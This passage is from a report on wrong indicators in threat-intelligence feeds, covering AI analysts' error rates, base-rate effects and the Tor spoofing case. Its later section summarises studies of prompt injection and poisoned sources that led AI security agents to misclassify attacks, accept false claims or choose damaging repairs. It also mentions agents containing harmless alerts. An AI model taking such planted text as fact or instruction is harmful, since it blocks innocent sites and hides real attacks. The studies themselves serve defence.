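Bouwman and colleagues read the low overlap as a sign that each vendor sees only a small part of what the attackers do. The low overlap also makes wholesale copying between the two vendors unlikely. It is almost no evidence about accuracy, since an entry that only one vendor has could be a discovery or a mistake. *TIBlender* (2026) describes a system that collects indicators from social media. A large share of the indicators it reported were missing from six public feeds, but when two security engineers audited 1,000 of its reports by hand, errors and unsupported indicators did not explain most of the gap. An indicator's absence from other feeds is therefore only weak evidence that it is wrong.

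Paying customers don't seem to have a better test. Bouwman and colleagues interviewed 14 professionals who used paid intelligence, and several thought it more accurate than the free kind. When pressed, they said they meant that the paid feeds were smaller and more selective, so their analysts wasted less time on false positives. Hardly any academic data on the expensive feeds has appeared since. *A Case-Control Measurement Study of OSINT Source Effectiveness for Critical Infrastructure Defense* (2026) still relies on the 2.5% to 4.0% figure because the researchers did not buy any enterprise feeds.

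Another approach is to run the indicators through scanning services. Jin and colleagues looked up 672,985 indicators from 2020 and 2021, part of their collection of public STIX data, on three popular services and counted how many each service flagged as malicious.

| Type of indicator | VirusTotal | Hybrid Analysis | MetaDefender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web addresses | 97% | 2% | 92% |
| File hashes | 78% | 42% | 77% |
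| Network addresses | 51% | 9% | 30% |
| Domains | 40% | 9% | 18% |

The table's columns disagree too much for all of them to be measuring accuracy. VirusTotal flagged 97% of the web addresses in the public feeds, while Hybrid Analysis flagged 2% of the same addresses. VirusTotal's column alone would make the feeds look excellent for web addresses and terrible for domains. Jin and colleagues warn that an unflagged indicator isn't necessarily wrong, and more recent evidence supports them. *BotScan* (2026) identified 382 live addresses belonging to botnets, which are networks of hijacked devices, and checked them against threat intelligence services. VirusTotal missed 82 of them, and IBM's X-Force service labelled 302 benign.

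Some entries were probably once correct but had become outdated, because Jin and colleagues used the latest scan results and network addresses change hands quickly. Only 1.4% of the indicators in the newer version of STIX had an end date, so subscribers' software usually had no instruction to remove old ones.

A flag from a scanner is weak evidence too. The 97% counts a web address as malicious if just one of VirusTotal's engines flagged it, and the figure falls to 88% if five engines must flag it. Most of the web addresses came from one producer, PhishTank. VirusTotal flagged 99.8% of those, compared with 78% of the addresses with no named producer. Addresses with a named producer may be more reliable, but VirusTotal's engines can also draw on PhishTank's public list, and if they do, some of their flags are not independent evidence that an address is malicious.

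Jin and colleagues found that the claims attached to indicators were the lowest-quality part of the data. In 19% of the entries meant to name an attacker, producers had entered the name of a piece of malware or a technique instead. The researchers also checked links between indicators and attackers against 4,042 reports from well-known security companies. In the newer STIX data, only 46% of the links they could check agreed with the reports. The damaging mistake in the MeetingTV case was also a wrong claim attached to an indicator.

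### A test on real lookups

All these studies examine what is on the lists, not how many people would run into a listed domain. *Is Protective DNS Blocking the Wild West?* (Plonka, Palacio and Perouli, 2025) compared three free blocklists that claim to cover only threats with a week of name lookups from June 2025 on a network that serves schools, universities and other public institutions in Wisconsin. Users looked up 1.79 million different names that week. One blocklist would have blocked 27 of them, another 236 and the third 2,907.

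No name appeared on all three lists, and any two lists shared at most 27 names. One list's curator kept blocking a frequently visited domain that another list's curator made sure nobody blocked. The researchers could not easily find out why a given name was on a list, and they expect automated and AI-driven blocking decisions to make this more confusing.

Plonka and colleagues did not check which of the matched names were really malicious, so their study gives no error rate either. All three lists together matched about 3,100 names, fewer than two in every thousand. Perhaps the lists missed a lot, but even if there were several times as many malicious names, nearly all the names people look up would still be legitimate.

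### Small error rates and long lists

Because malicious domains are rare, an extremely accurate detector can still produce a list full of mistakes. Suppose that one in 1,000 of the 1.79 million names from Wisconsin is malicious. That makes 1,790 malicious names and 1,788,210 legitimate ones. Now suppose a detector catches 95% of the malicious names and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the legitimate ones, which most people would consider excellent.

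It correctly flags 1,700 malicious names. It also wrongly flags 0.1% of the 1,788,210 legitimate names, or 1,788. The resulting blocklist has 3,488 entries, and 51% of them are wrong.

In general, if $m$ is the share of names that are malicious, $d$ the share of malicious names that the detector catches, and $f$ the share of legitimate names that it wrongly flags, then

$$\text{share of the list that is wrong} = \frac{f(1-m)}{f(1-m) + dm}$$

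The result depends heavily on $m$, which is the number nobody knows. The table keeps $d$ at 95% and varies the other two.

| Malicious names | Legitimate names wrongly flagged | Correct entries | Wrong entries | Share of list wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.1% | 17,005 | 1,772 | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 1,700 | 1,788 | 51% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.01% | 1,700 | 179 | 10% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 170 | 1,790 | 91% |

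The first, second and fourth rows show the same detector, so a vendor can truthfully quote a false positive rate of 0.1% for all three. If malicious names are ten times rarer than the developers assumed, the number of wrong entries barely changes, but the number of correct ones falls to about a tenth. Developers who test a detector on a sample that is half malicious will see a list that is about 99.9% correct, and the problem will appear only when they run it on ordinary traffic.

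Real systems do better than this crude model. They leave out popular domains before they flag anything, combine several kinds of evidence, and concentrate on names that already look suspicious. Each step raises the share of malicious names among those the detector evaluates.

The arithmetic also applies to a single investigation. Suppose a log from an infected computer contains 42 domains, of which two belong to the attacker and 40 to update services, advertisers and ordinary websites. An analyst, human or AI, identifies both of the attacker's domains but wrongly flags one in 20 of the others, or two domains. Half of the four domains on the published list are then wrong, although the analyst judged 40 of the 42 correctly.

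## What mistakes do AI analysts make?

An analyst can judge 40 of 42 domains correctly and still publish a list that is half wrong. In a 2026 test, researchers gave three language models raw records of malware activity, and between 22% and 49% of the indicators the models reported were wrong. The models also missed more than two-thirds of the real indicators. Simple rules did much worse than the models at avoiding wrong entries, which is a large part of the case for using the models.

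Researchers score this work on precision, the share of reported indicators that belong to the attack, and recall, the share of the attack's indicators that the analyst reports. A wrong indicator lowers precision and can end up blocked on other networks, while a missed one lowers recall and leaves subscribers without a warning.

### Accuracy on raw evidence

The test with the malware records was the first of four pilot studies that Vasan and colleagues ran after surveying 18 practitioners. They chose this material because of the survey results. Seventeen of the practitioners work from evidence collected by running malware in isolation. Fifteen picked filtering out noise as a way AI could help them produce intelligence from logs, but 16 of the 18 doubted that it could do so reliably.

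Vasan and colleagues ran 49 malware samples in a security vendor's sandbox and gave the reports to Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and GLM 5.2, an open-weight model that an organisation can run on its own hardware. They used four reports to adjust the instructions and tested the models on the other 45. Two analysts independently marked the real indicators, then settled their disagreements by discussion. The final 1,472 indicators were files, network artifacts, registry keys (Windows settings) and mutexes (named locks that programs use to coordinate). Each model read each report three times, and an item counted only if the model listed it at least twice.

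| | Correct | Wrong | Missed | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 365 | 105 | 1,107 | 78% | 25% |
| GPT-5.5 | 363 | 145 | 1,109 | 71% | 25% |
| GLM 5.2 | 461 | 451 | 1,011 | 51% | 31% |
| Rule: everything the malware created or changed | 1,472 | 2,115 | 0 | 41% | 100% |
| Rule: everything in the report | 1,472 | 15,019 | 0 | 9% | 100% |

Opus 4.8 made about two false accusations per sandbox report, GPT-5.5 about three and GLM 5.2 about ten. The stricter rule made 47.

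The models missed so much because they judged items by how they looked. They reported suspicious-looking names and missed ordinary-looking ones, such as a path in a legitimate program's folder that the malware had altered. A typical report held about 33 real indicators, and a model returned roughly ten of them. The loss may be smaller than it sounds, since many of the 33 were nearly identical paths from a single behaviour.

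These figures are less informative about domains than about files. The three models averaged 80% precision on files but 67% overall, so they were probably less precise on the remaining types, which include the addresses and domains that blocklists carry. Counting only answers that came up twice probably removed some one-off errors, so an organisation that runs a model once may see more. However, all three models already have successors, which may do better.

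### Harmless strings

Some wrong entries are strings that only look like indicators. *CyberThreat-Eval* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested older models on tasks from the daily work of a threat intelligence team at a large technology company. In one case, a model reported the identifier of a code commit as the hash of a malicious file. A commit is a saved change to source code, and Git, the usual tool for tracking these changes, normally labels each one with 40 hexadecimal digits. A SHA-1 file hash has the same format, so only the surrounding text shows which is which.

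On a blocklist, that identifier is unlikely to match any file, though it could mislead an analyst. A wrongly listed website does more harm. The two engineers who audited 1,000 reports from *TIBlender*, the system that collects indicators from social media, found 20 that described no threat anyone could act on. In 12 of the 20, the system had kept the website of a news outlet, a security vendor or a reference source as an indicator. The posts had been discussing an article about an attack, and the system mistook the article's address for part of the attack.

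The 2% failure rate and the 22% to 49% in the sandbox test measure different things. The auditors judged whole reports, and a report with one wrong indicator could still describe a real threat. Two other models also filtered out weak cases before the system published anything.

Precision also depends on the source material. The author of an article or post has usually already separated the attacker's domains from everything else, whereas the reader of a sandbox report has to do that. This probably explains why Chen and colleagues measured higher precision with much weaker models. On indicators in published articles, GPT-4o reached 82%, o3-mini 85%, and a version of GPT-4o with extra security training 88%. A smaller model with the same training reached only 69%.

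### Victims and bystanders

In another pilot, Vasan and colleagues indirectly tested whether the models could tell a victim's machines from an attacker's. They took five accounts of real intrusions from The DFIR Report, a site that documents such cases, and added an invented victim to each, with employees, machine names and internal addresses. A model then had to remove the victim's details and leave the attacker's. The scores cover four of the accounts, which contained 92 of the added details.

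When told to put the victim's privacy first, Opus 4.8 removed all 92 of the victim's details and only one other item. GPT-5.5 removed 91 of the details, along with 50 items that identified nobody. When told to put the report's usefulness first, each of the three models left in three to ten of the victim's details, and all three left in the same three internal addresses.

Leaving an internal address in a report is mainly a privacy failure, but the address can also become a wrong indicator. A subscriber whose software collects every address in the report would collect it along with the attacker's. Many organisations use the same address ranges for their internal networks, so a subscriber that blocked the address could cut off one of its own machines. The pilot doesn't show how often this would happen, because the models were removing details rather than choosing indicators.

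Legitimate tools and services can get listed as threats because attackers also use them. Vasan and colleagues note that earlier extraction systems may report the hash of PowerShell, a standard Windows tool that attackers misuse, as if it were malware. *TIBlender* made a similar mistake with shared hosting. In a small number of cases, it listed the parent domain of a shared service, and blocking that domain would block every customer. It avoided this mistake in April 2026, when it reported an attack in which download links on the website of CPUID, which makes the program CPU-Z, led to malware in one customer's space at r2.dev, a storage service. There it correctly named that customer's host. Koi's listing of MeetingTV's domain was probably a similar error, whether a person or an AI made it.

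### Claims without support

A model can also be right that a domain or file is malicious but wrong about what it did. In a third pilot, Vasan and colleagues asked the models which attack techniques each of the 45 sandbox reports demonstrated, using ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. The models found most of the 254 techniques that the analysts had marked. But Opus 4.8 also named 161 that the analysts hadn't, GPT-5.5 named 102 and GLM 5.2 named 74. Every model missed the same ten techniques in some reports where they occurred and named them in others where they didn't. The models knew the catalogue well but had difficulty deciding whether a given report contained evidence of a technique.

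The last pilot covered the step just before sharing. The models received an analyst's findings on each of four intrusions and had to write them up as a STIX file. Every file was valid and contained all the indicators and techniques supplied. The models then had to add links, such as which hash identified which program. There were 38 correct links, but Opus 4.8 asserted 48, GPT-5.5 67 and GLM 5.2 73. In some files, for example, the models also attached one program's hash to other programs. STIX validation software would accept all of these links.

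Each model also classified 21 pieces of software as either malware or ordinary tools that the intruders had misused, and each got 19 right. This label affects blocking because a recipient can safely block malware at once, but may be using an ordinary tool legitimately on its own network.

The table gives precision, then recall, for the tasks other than finding indicators. The percentages follow from Vasan and colleagues' counts.

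| Task | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | GLM 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming attack techniques | 59%, 89% | 66%, 79% | 72%, 73% |
| Removing the victim's details, privacy first | 99%, 100% | 65%, 99% | 89%, 97% |
| Removing the victim's details, usefulness first | 88%, 91% | 80%, 89% | 88%, 97% |
| Linking items in a STIX file | 71%, 89% | 57%, 100% | 52%, 100% |

Some models reported indicators that weren't in the evidence. *SCRIPTIOC-BENCH* (Kim, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested models on finding indicators in 634 malicious scripts. When a script was difficult, the smaller models often copied the sample indicators from their instructions. Larger models more often garbled something that was in the script.

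Unsupported claims were less common in *TIBlender*'s output. In 38 of the 1,000 reports, the auditors found at least one indicator that no source post or lookup supported. Four of the 20 reports that failed outright presented discussion of a software flaw as active use by attackers.

### Attribution by resemblance

Attackers rent the same servers, buy the same malware and copy each other's methods, so two unrelated attacks can look alike. *Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence* (Meng, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes an example from a bank network in Eastern Europe. An AI agent had to explain unusual outgoing traffic and blamed QakBot, a well-known malware family, because the indicators resembled QakBot's. The traffic was actually going to servers for another family, IcedID.

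Meng and colleagues classified the failures of general models, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, and of agents built for security work, on a large set of threat intelligence tasks. Errors like the QakBot one, which they call spurious correlations, appeared in 20% of cases for the general models and 12% for the agents. Conflicting sources caused problems in 36% of cases for the general models and 26% for the agents. In one such case, an agent attributed a single incident to two criminal groups because its feeds disagreed. The general models failed to cope with new or unfamiliar threats in 34% of cases, and the agents in 31%.

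A case could count under several headings, so the percentages don't add up to an overall error rate. Many of the tasks didn't involve indicators. People checked only a small part of the sorting, and a panel of four models did the rest. The ranking is probably more reliable than the exact numbers.

Blaming the wrong malware family becomes dangerous when an analyst uses the attribution to look for more indicators. The mistake doesn't block an innocent site by itself, because the servers in the bank's traffic were hostile either way. But an analyst who thinks the attack is QakBot will search for domains that resemble QakBot's, and may add some that have no connection with the incident. Koi's researchers found meetingtv.us by moving from one shared domain to the next in much this way. Attackers can also reuse other groups' indicators to encourage such mistakes.

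### What the models miss

Kim and colleagues found that recall fell when indicators took more work to recover from a script. A script might contain a web address in plain text, in a standard encoding, or in fragments that the program puts together as it runs. The best models found up to 92% of the plain-text indicators but only 31% to 46% of those that required following the program's logic. The strongest model scored 65.4 out of 100 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall. Models did worse on long scripts, and attackers often pad their scripts with repetitive code.

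A list from an AI analyst will tend to contain what the attacker tried least to hide, so an empty list doesn't show that a script is harmless.

### Agents that can investigate

Vasan and colleagues had their models read each sandbox report in a single pass, and they expected agents that work in smaller steps to do better. *LEGION* (Amouyal, Glick and colleagues, 2026) tested agents of this kind, which could search logs and look up domains before reporting. The researchers all work for the security company Legion Security and ran the tests in simulated companies.

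The smaller simulated company is a healthcare business with more than 300 employees and 600,000 logged events, and the larger has more than two million events. The simulator adds innocent activity that resembles an attack, such as logins from abroad by travelling employees. A security expert wrote 74 attack scenarios, ranging from single actions lasting minutes to campaigns lasting several days. An agent starts with one short alert, investigates, and writes a report listing the attacker's addresses, domains, web links and email addresses.

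GPT-5.5 ran in five designs, including one that worked freely and one that split the work among specialist agents. Recall was between 82% and 88%, so the agents found most of the indicators, unlike the models in the sandbox test. Precision was between 61% and 72%, so about three or four in every ten indicators they reported were wrong. The two tests used different evidence and different kinds of indicator, so the better recall may not come from the agents' ability to investigate.

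Precision was lowest on the shortest and simplest attacks, at 56% and 59% in the two companies. These attacks probably leave few real indicators, so one or two wrong ones make up much of the list. The agents also struggled to follow slow attacks. In one scenario, criminals diverted invoice payments with ordinary-looking emails spread over weeks, and the agents reported between 38% and 75% of the conclusions that a competent investigator should have reached.

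Amouyal and colleagues then ran four other models in the smaller company with fewer repetitions. In the free-working design, the results were:

| Model | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 75% | 79% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71% | 75% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56% | 82% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52% | 80% |

The models differed much more in how many wrong indicators they reported than in how many real ones they found. The setup also made a difference. In another one, labeled "multi-agent" in the results, Opus 4.7 found 99% of the indicators, but 60% of what it reported was wrong.

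More noise made little difference. In one design, tripling the amount of suspicious-looking innocent activity lowered precision from 69% to 67%, and tripling the number of events lowered it to 65%. Precision rose slightly when the agents lost the tools that pick out risky users and suspicious processes and got less detail from threat intelligence lookups. It went from 64% to 69% in the free-working design and from 69% to 72% in another, while recall fell by a few points. Perhaps the agents had been repeating the tools' suspicions as their own findings. The differences are small, but a model that does this would pass on its tools' errors as well as make its own.

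The study's example alert shows how easily a victim can end up on a list. Under "Initial Indicators" it gives one email address, which belongs to the employee the attacker targeted.

### Compared with rules and people

In the sandbox test, the fixed rules reported far more wrong entries than the models did. Amouyal and colleagues compared their agents with fixed sequences of expert-written searches, with a language model writing up the results. The agents had higher recall and higher F1 for indicators.

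*Uncovering Reliable Indicators* (Froudakis, Avgetidis and colleagues, 2025) tested iocsearcher, a rule-based tool that finds strings formatted like indicators, on ten threat reports in which two analysts had confirmed 517 indicators. The tool missed only nine but reported 126 wrong ones. Fifty-two of the false reports were harmless items, including github.com, msn.com and the address of a public name resolver. The tool also mistook fragments such as "do.zip" and "asp.net" for domains, because .zip and .net are valid domain endings.

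*TIBlender* tested its system and iocsearcher on the same social media posts. On every platform, iocsearcher returned more indicators, but about 15% to 16% of its domains were among the million most popular websites, compared with 2% to 4% of *TIBlender*'s. Criminals use popular services too, so a popular domain isn't always a wrong entry, but the size of the gap suggests that the language models were using context.

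Most of these tests treat human analysts' agreed labels as the correct answers, so they can't measure human error. This makes it harder to tell whether AI analysts make more mistakes than people. Amouyal and colleagues are still working on a comparison with human investigators.

The best direct evidence is about people who work with a model. Froudakis and colleagues built a tool in which a language model labels each possible indicator in a threat report and explains why, and an analyst confirms or corrects the label. In their evaluation, junior analysts made fewer errors with the tool than without it, and labelling took 43% less time. This doesn't show how well the model would label indicators without an analyst.

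Human analysts also miss things. Microsoft's analysts use an agent that Chen and colleagues developed. In one case, it pointed out that many MikroTik routers shipped with an administrator account and a blank password, and that attackers were exploiting this. The expert reviewing the case had read several articles on the subject without noticing it.

### How much authority the agents have

The tests measure a model's judgement, but the harm also depends on whether anyone lets it act. *OpenSec* (2026) makes this point about incident-response agents, which could classify nearly every alert correctly and still shut down machines in response to almost all of them, including the harmless ones. In its simulated attacks, GPT-5.2 acted to contain the attack at the fourth step, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 investigated for the first 70% of the episode. Two models with the same permissions might therefore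 intervene at very different points in an attack.

The surveys point to modest use so far. Only three of the 18 practitioners in Vasan and colleagues' study used language models to analyse logs. Fifteen named unreliable output as an obstacle to using AI in their work, and 13 expected AI systems to introduce inaccuracies into shared data. All 18 work in teams that routinely produce intelligence, so they may be more cautious than companies that buy an agent because they have no such team. *OpenSec* cites a 2025 count by the market research firm Omdia of more than 50 startups offering AI agents for security operations, but the count doesn't measure how many customers let the agents act without approval.

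Working systems range from assistants to fully automatic publishers. The agent that Microsoft's analysts use gathers sources, checks technical details against outside databases and drafts reports, which experts then review and correct. Chen and colleagues, who developed the agent, write that it cannot yet do the whole job without human oversight. These are the company's own results, but a developer has little reason to understate what its product can do.

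Over 31 days in March and April 2026, *TIBlender* produced 8,288 threat reports without human approval, at a cost of about $37 a day. It can export them as STIX files for other security software to load. An audit of 1,000 reports came afterwards. This was a research deployment, and its developers don't describe any network that blocked connections based on its reports.

Conventional software has had this kind of authority for years. Customers' firewalls already act on automatic verdicts from the vendor that Liu and colleagues studied. A company could add a language model to such a system without giving it any new power to block. None of these studies shows how many vendors have added one.

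## Can an outsider plant a false indicator?

Yes, and in 2024 an attacker did something very close to this without AI, by forging internet traffic so that it seemed to come from servers in the Tor anonymity network. Automated complaints then led hosting companies to suspend or block some of those servers. AI analysts give outsiders more ways to try. In recent tests, they usually believed planted claims they couldn't check and rejected claims that the evidence in front of them contradicted. But most of these tests tried to make an AI overlook something dangerous, so they are only indirect evidence about whether an outsider could get something harmless listed as a threat.

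### What an attacker gains

An attacker who plants a false indicator can choose the target, most obviously to cut off a rival or a critic, whereas an AI analyst's honest mistake affects whichever site is in the evidence. MeetingTV's founder spent months asking vendors to unblock the company's domains, though nobody has alleged that anyone planted that entry. An attacker could achieve the same result without breaking into the victim's systems, because other people's firewalls would do the blocking. The antivirus company Kaspersky has denied an accusation that it sabotaged competitors by tricking their products into flagging harmless files.

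False entries can also damage the feed that carries them. Subscribers who find their own suppliers blocked may switch the feed from blocking to alerts, or drop it, and lose the protection of its correct entries. *Challenges and Opportunities of Blockchain for Cyber Threat Intelligence Sharing* (2022) describes a hypothetical "Denial-of-Intelligence" attack, in which attackers flood a sharing platform with bogus reports to hide the first victim's genuine warning. This would suit a criminal who wants to use the same technique on many victims before anyone notices.

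An outsider can plant a false indicator by forging evidence that sensors record, submitting or publishing a false report, or writing text to mislead the AI that reads it.

### Forged evidence and the Tor relays

Tor hides where its users are by passing their encrypted traffic through several volunteer-run servers called relays. The Tor Project, which develops the software, described the attack in *Defending the Tor network* (gus, 2024). On 20 October 2024, operators of Tor's directory authorities, the servers that maintain the list of relays, began to receive complaints that their servers were scanning other people's machines for open services. Relay operators soon received similar complaints. Somebody was sending connection requests that falsely gave the addresses of Tor servers as the sender.

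Networks that received the requests recorded them as scans, and some of these networks automatically complain to the company that hosts the sender's address. Hosting companies such as OVH and Hetzner therefore received complaints about customers who had not scanned anyone. Most of the targets were relays that connect only to Tor users and other relays, so they had no reason to contact any other machines.

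The attack took a few relays offline temporarily and didn't affect Tor's users. Some hosting companies suspended operators' accounts or blocked the directory authorities' addresses. The forged traffic stopped on 7 November, after relay operators, the research group InterSecLab and the monitoring company GreyNoise helped trace its origin. The next day, the Tor Project was still trying to get accounts restored and addresses unblocked. gus thinks the attacker probably wanted to get the addresses onto blocklists, but this is a guess because the account of the attack doesn't name a culprit.

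Very little evidence was enough to trigger a complaint. In *Tor relays source IPs spoofed to mass-scan port 22*, a mailing-list thread, one operator reported that Hetzner had forwarded a complaint about nine forged connection attempts over two days. Much of the reporting came from a single security company, which was criticized in *A plea to ignore abuse reports from "watchdogcyberdefense.com"*, a discussion among network operators. According to the person who started the discussion, the company said it looked up each sender on VirusTotal, which showed the address as infected. Even if that was right, the lookup could show only that an address had a bad reputation, not that it had sent this particular traffic.

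Another participant said that people had been selling the same trick on criminal forums some years earlier as a way to get others disconnected. The trick had produced so many false complaints from Hetzner that the participant's team now throws away every abuse report Hetzner sends, including any genuine ones.

Hetzner seems to have been fairly careful. In an earlier thread, *Tor relays source IPs spoofed to mass-scan port 22?*, one operator passed on a message from Hetzner's legal team, which was monitoring the situation and did not usually act on reports of this kind. At Hetzner, at least, the automatic complaints did not usually lead to automatic suspension.

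Networks could also have avoided sending almost all of these reports by complaining only about completed connections. When a request carries a forged sender, the reply goes to the real owner of the address, so the connection is never completed. An AI analyst that saw only the log of requests would probably have made the same mistake as the automated systems, since nothing in such a log marks a sender as forged. An analyst that could look things up might have done better, because the Tor Project publishes its list of relays and twenty relays scanning at once would look odd.

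Attackers can also forge evidence inside malware. *ARBITRA* (2026) cites the 2018 Olympic Destroyer operation, in which the hacking group Sandworm built its malware to resemble that of Lazarus Group. Western governments tie Sandworm to Russian military intelligence and Lazarus Group to North Korea. Sandworm wanted investigators to blame the wrong attacker, a mistake that can also lead an analyst to list unrelated domains.

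### False reports

Anyone can submit a file or web address to VirusTotal or publish a blog post. Koi's list spread from a blog post to public resolvers, so a false list could presumably do the same if it came from a source that vendors already trusted. Gaining that trust is much harder for an attacker than writing the report.

In 2021, when language models were much weaker, researchers tested whether one could write convincing fake threat reports. They trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on security news, vulnerability records and reports about hacking groups, then used it to continue genuine texts from their opening sentences. Ten security professionals, with 15 years' experience on average, each judged 56 texts as true or fake. They accepted 220 of the 280 fakes (79%) and 206 of the 280 genuine texts (74%), so they did no better than chance at telling them apart.

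The participants weren't allowed to look anything up, so the study tested whether the fakes sounded right. An analyst at work can check whether other sources mention the attack. The researchers also fed a fake report to software that turns threat reports into a searchable database, and the software stored the invented details alongside the real ones.

More recent experiments have tested whether AI systems accept such reports. In *AuthRank*, Jia, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) built a system that answers questions from about 300 excerpts from threat reports and news. They added one invented blog post that described a domain as harmless, though in their scenario it belonged to an attacker preparing a malware campaign. When asked about the domain, the system called it benign, because nothing else in the collection mentioned it.

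The defence scores each document by how much other documents support it, much as Google's early ranking method scored web pages. A document gains authority when later documents build on what it reported, and its author's earlier work counts too. With the scores switched on, the system answered that it didn't know whether the domain was dangerous.

They also planted ten false texts about a known hacking group in each of five test cases. The system answered correctly in four. In the fifth, it retrieved only false texts and declined to answer.

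Five cases and one domain are too few to give a success rate. The defence also scores a genuine first report from an unknown author as badly as a lie, a drawback that Jia and colleagues acknowledge but didn't measure. First reports are often the ones subscribers most need.

A larger test, by Park, Choi and Nam (2026), in *Poisoned Playbooks*, gave false technical write-ups to AI security agents that were trying to work out how to exploit software flaws. Each write-up made a false claim, for example that the software had a protection that it didn't have. The researchers tried this with 11 real flaws, using Claude Opus 4.6:

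| Type of flaw | Flaws tested | Agent accepted the false claim |
|---|---|---|
| Well documented before the model's training ended | 3 | 0 |
| Newer, and the agent had no way to check the claim | 7 | 7 |
| Newer, but the model knew enough about the software to see the error | 1 | 0 |

An older version of Claude had accepted the claim in the last row. The researchers also tested the agents on hacking puzzles. When a false write-up was the only source on the point at issue, Claude accepted its claim in all five puzzles tested, and GPT-5.3 and Gemini 3.0 Pro did so in all nine. The agents rejected a write-up when they could see that the source code contradicted it.

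Park, Choi and Nam conclude that whether an agent adopted the claim depended mainly on what evidence it could use to refute it. Better models can refute more claims because they know more, but reasoning cannot supply a fact that the agent cannot observe. None of the agents tried extra checks that might have settled the question, such as testing how the software behaved.

At least one test has found a smaller effect. In one example from *RAG-targeted Adversarial Attack on LLM-based Threat Detection and Mitigation Framework* (2025), tampering with a system's reference text lowered the rating of ChatGPT-5 Thinking's analysis of a port scan from 10 to 8 out of 10.

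### Text that misleads the model

Attackers can write some of the text in a victim's logs, because servers record the web addresses visitors request, the usernames they try and the descriptions their browsers send. A language model that reads these logs may treat the attacker's text as a fact or an instruction. This is a form of prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions or misleading statements in material that a model will read.

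In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) measured how often this works. They generated artificial logs, added misleading text to the entries that recorded attacks, and asked GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, to classify each entry, summarise it or recommend a response. They counted the misleading text as successful if the model called the attack harmless, played it down, or advised doing nothing. The table shows the average success rate across four types of misleading text.

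| Defence | Classifying | Summarising | Recommending a response | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 38% | 21% | 27% |
| Model told that log contents are untrusted | 8% | 31% | 13% | 17% |
| Same, with suspicious phrases removed | 11% | 19% | 9% | 13% |
| Same as the second row, with the model limited to fixed answers | 12% | 16% | 8% | 12% |

The averages understate the problem because a real attacker would use whichever method worked best. A blunt order to ignore previous instructions never got an attack classified as harmless. Text that falsely claimed to come from someone in authority succeeded 68% of the time against the undefended model and 33% when the model could give only fixed answers. In summaries, text that imitated the log's own formatting succeeded 96% of the time without a defence and 38% with fixed answers.

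These results come from one old model on artificial logs, and newer models may resist misleading text better. It seems likely that such text could also make a harmless domain look hostile, but Pandey and Bhujang tested only attempts to hide attacks.

In *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues tricked AI agents that diagnose and repair faults in computer systems into making harmful changes. The agents ran on models such as GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. An outsider with no special access could get false explanations of a fault into the system's records, and the agents then chose a damaging repair, such as replacing a program with an older version that had a known security hole. The planted text offered a plausible diagnosis rather than orders, and it got past filters from Microsoft and Meta that look for prompt injection.

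That resembles a planted indicator more than an order to ignore instructions does, because a false indicator is also a plausible claim about the world. Before the agent reads the records, Pasquini and colleagues' defence removes text that outsiders could have written. It blocked their attacks without making the agents worse at their normal work. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a review of such agents, cautions that these experiments don't estimate how safe the agents are in production.

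An AI analyst can't discard everything an outsider wrote, since the attacker's domain may appear only there. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) proposes separating the details a cloud provider recorded itself from those a visitor supplied, and following leads only from the provider's records. It warns that human analysts could otherwise receive invented indicators and trust them because they came from a system that is usually right. The two kinds of detail can be easy to confuse. In the Tor case, the sender's address on an incomplete connection looked like something the network had recorded, but the attacker wrote it.

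### Would the usual checks catch it?

Someone might argue that planting false indicators adds little to the risk from honest mistakes. On this view, an organisation that guards against mistakes is also protected against planted indicators, because both have to pass the same checks, and people who submit false reports leave traces that can identify them.

A check that catches mistakes can also catch lies when it relies on evidence that the attacker can't write. For example, an allowlist protects a popular website whether someone reports it as malicious by mistake or on purpose. A lie about a well-known site also has to compete with years of other information, as false claims about well-documented flaws did in Park, Choi and Nam's test. In a formal sharing community, members who post false entries under their own names can expect to lose their membership.

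But an attacker, unlike an analyst who makes a mistake, is trying to get past the check and can pick a target for which it is weak. Small, obscure sites are the easiest to misrepresent because there is little independent information about them. A feed can't simply exclude obscure domains, because attackers' new domains are obscure too.

Asking for a second source helps only if the source is independent. If two services repeat the same planted report, an analyst who consults both will count it as two findings. Park and colleagues found that having the agent compare several documents greatly reduced its acceptance of false claims when correct documents were available, and they argue that it does little when there are none. Telling agents to separate the claims they could verify from the rest reduced acceptance from 100% to about zero in five of the puzzles, but those agents had source code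 to check. If nobody else has written about a domain, the instruction can at best lead the agent to report "unknown", and the subscriber still has to decide whether to block the domain.

Traces are of limited use in identifying who planted a false indicator. A throwaway account reveals little about its owner, and in the Tor case the sender's address in the logs pointed to the victims. Investigators found the real origin 18 days after the first complaints, whereas Koi's wrong entry spread in less than a week.

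## How does one error spread and gain credibility?

Suppose the freight company's verdict on parcel-invoices.example was wrong, and the domain belongs to a small billing firm whose site the infected computer happened to contact. The entry reaches other networks when organisations subscribe to the feed, when an aggregator merges the feed into a larger one, or when another vendor copies the entry into its own product. Direct subscription probably accounts for most of the spread. Copying is less common, but it can make a wrong entry look better supported over time. Anyone who doubts the entry can look up the domain, find the copies and take them for confirmation, even though nobody has learned anything new about the domain.

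### Subscription and aggregation

A made-up example shows how direct subscription multiplies mistakes. Suppose a feed publishes 1,000 indicators a day and 1% of them are wrong. It has 200 subscribers, 30% of them block automatically, and 62% of the errors get past their allowlists. The number of wrong block entries is then

$$1{,}000 \times 0.01 \times 0.62 \times 200 \times 0.30 = 372 \text{ a day}$$

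Only the 62% figure has some basis in data. In Liu and colleagues' study of complaints to a large vendor, at least 62% of the wrongly blocked domains had never been on a list of popular sites, and many allowlists start from such lists. The least certain number is the share of subscribers that block automatically. If it were 3% instead of 30%, there would be 37 wrong block entries a day.

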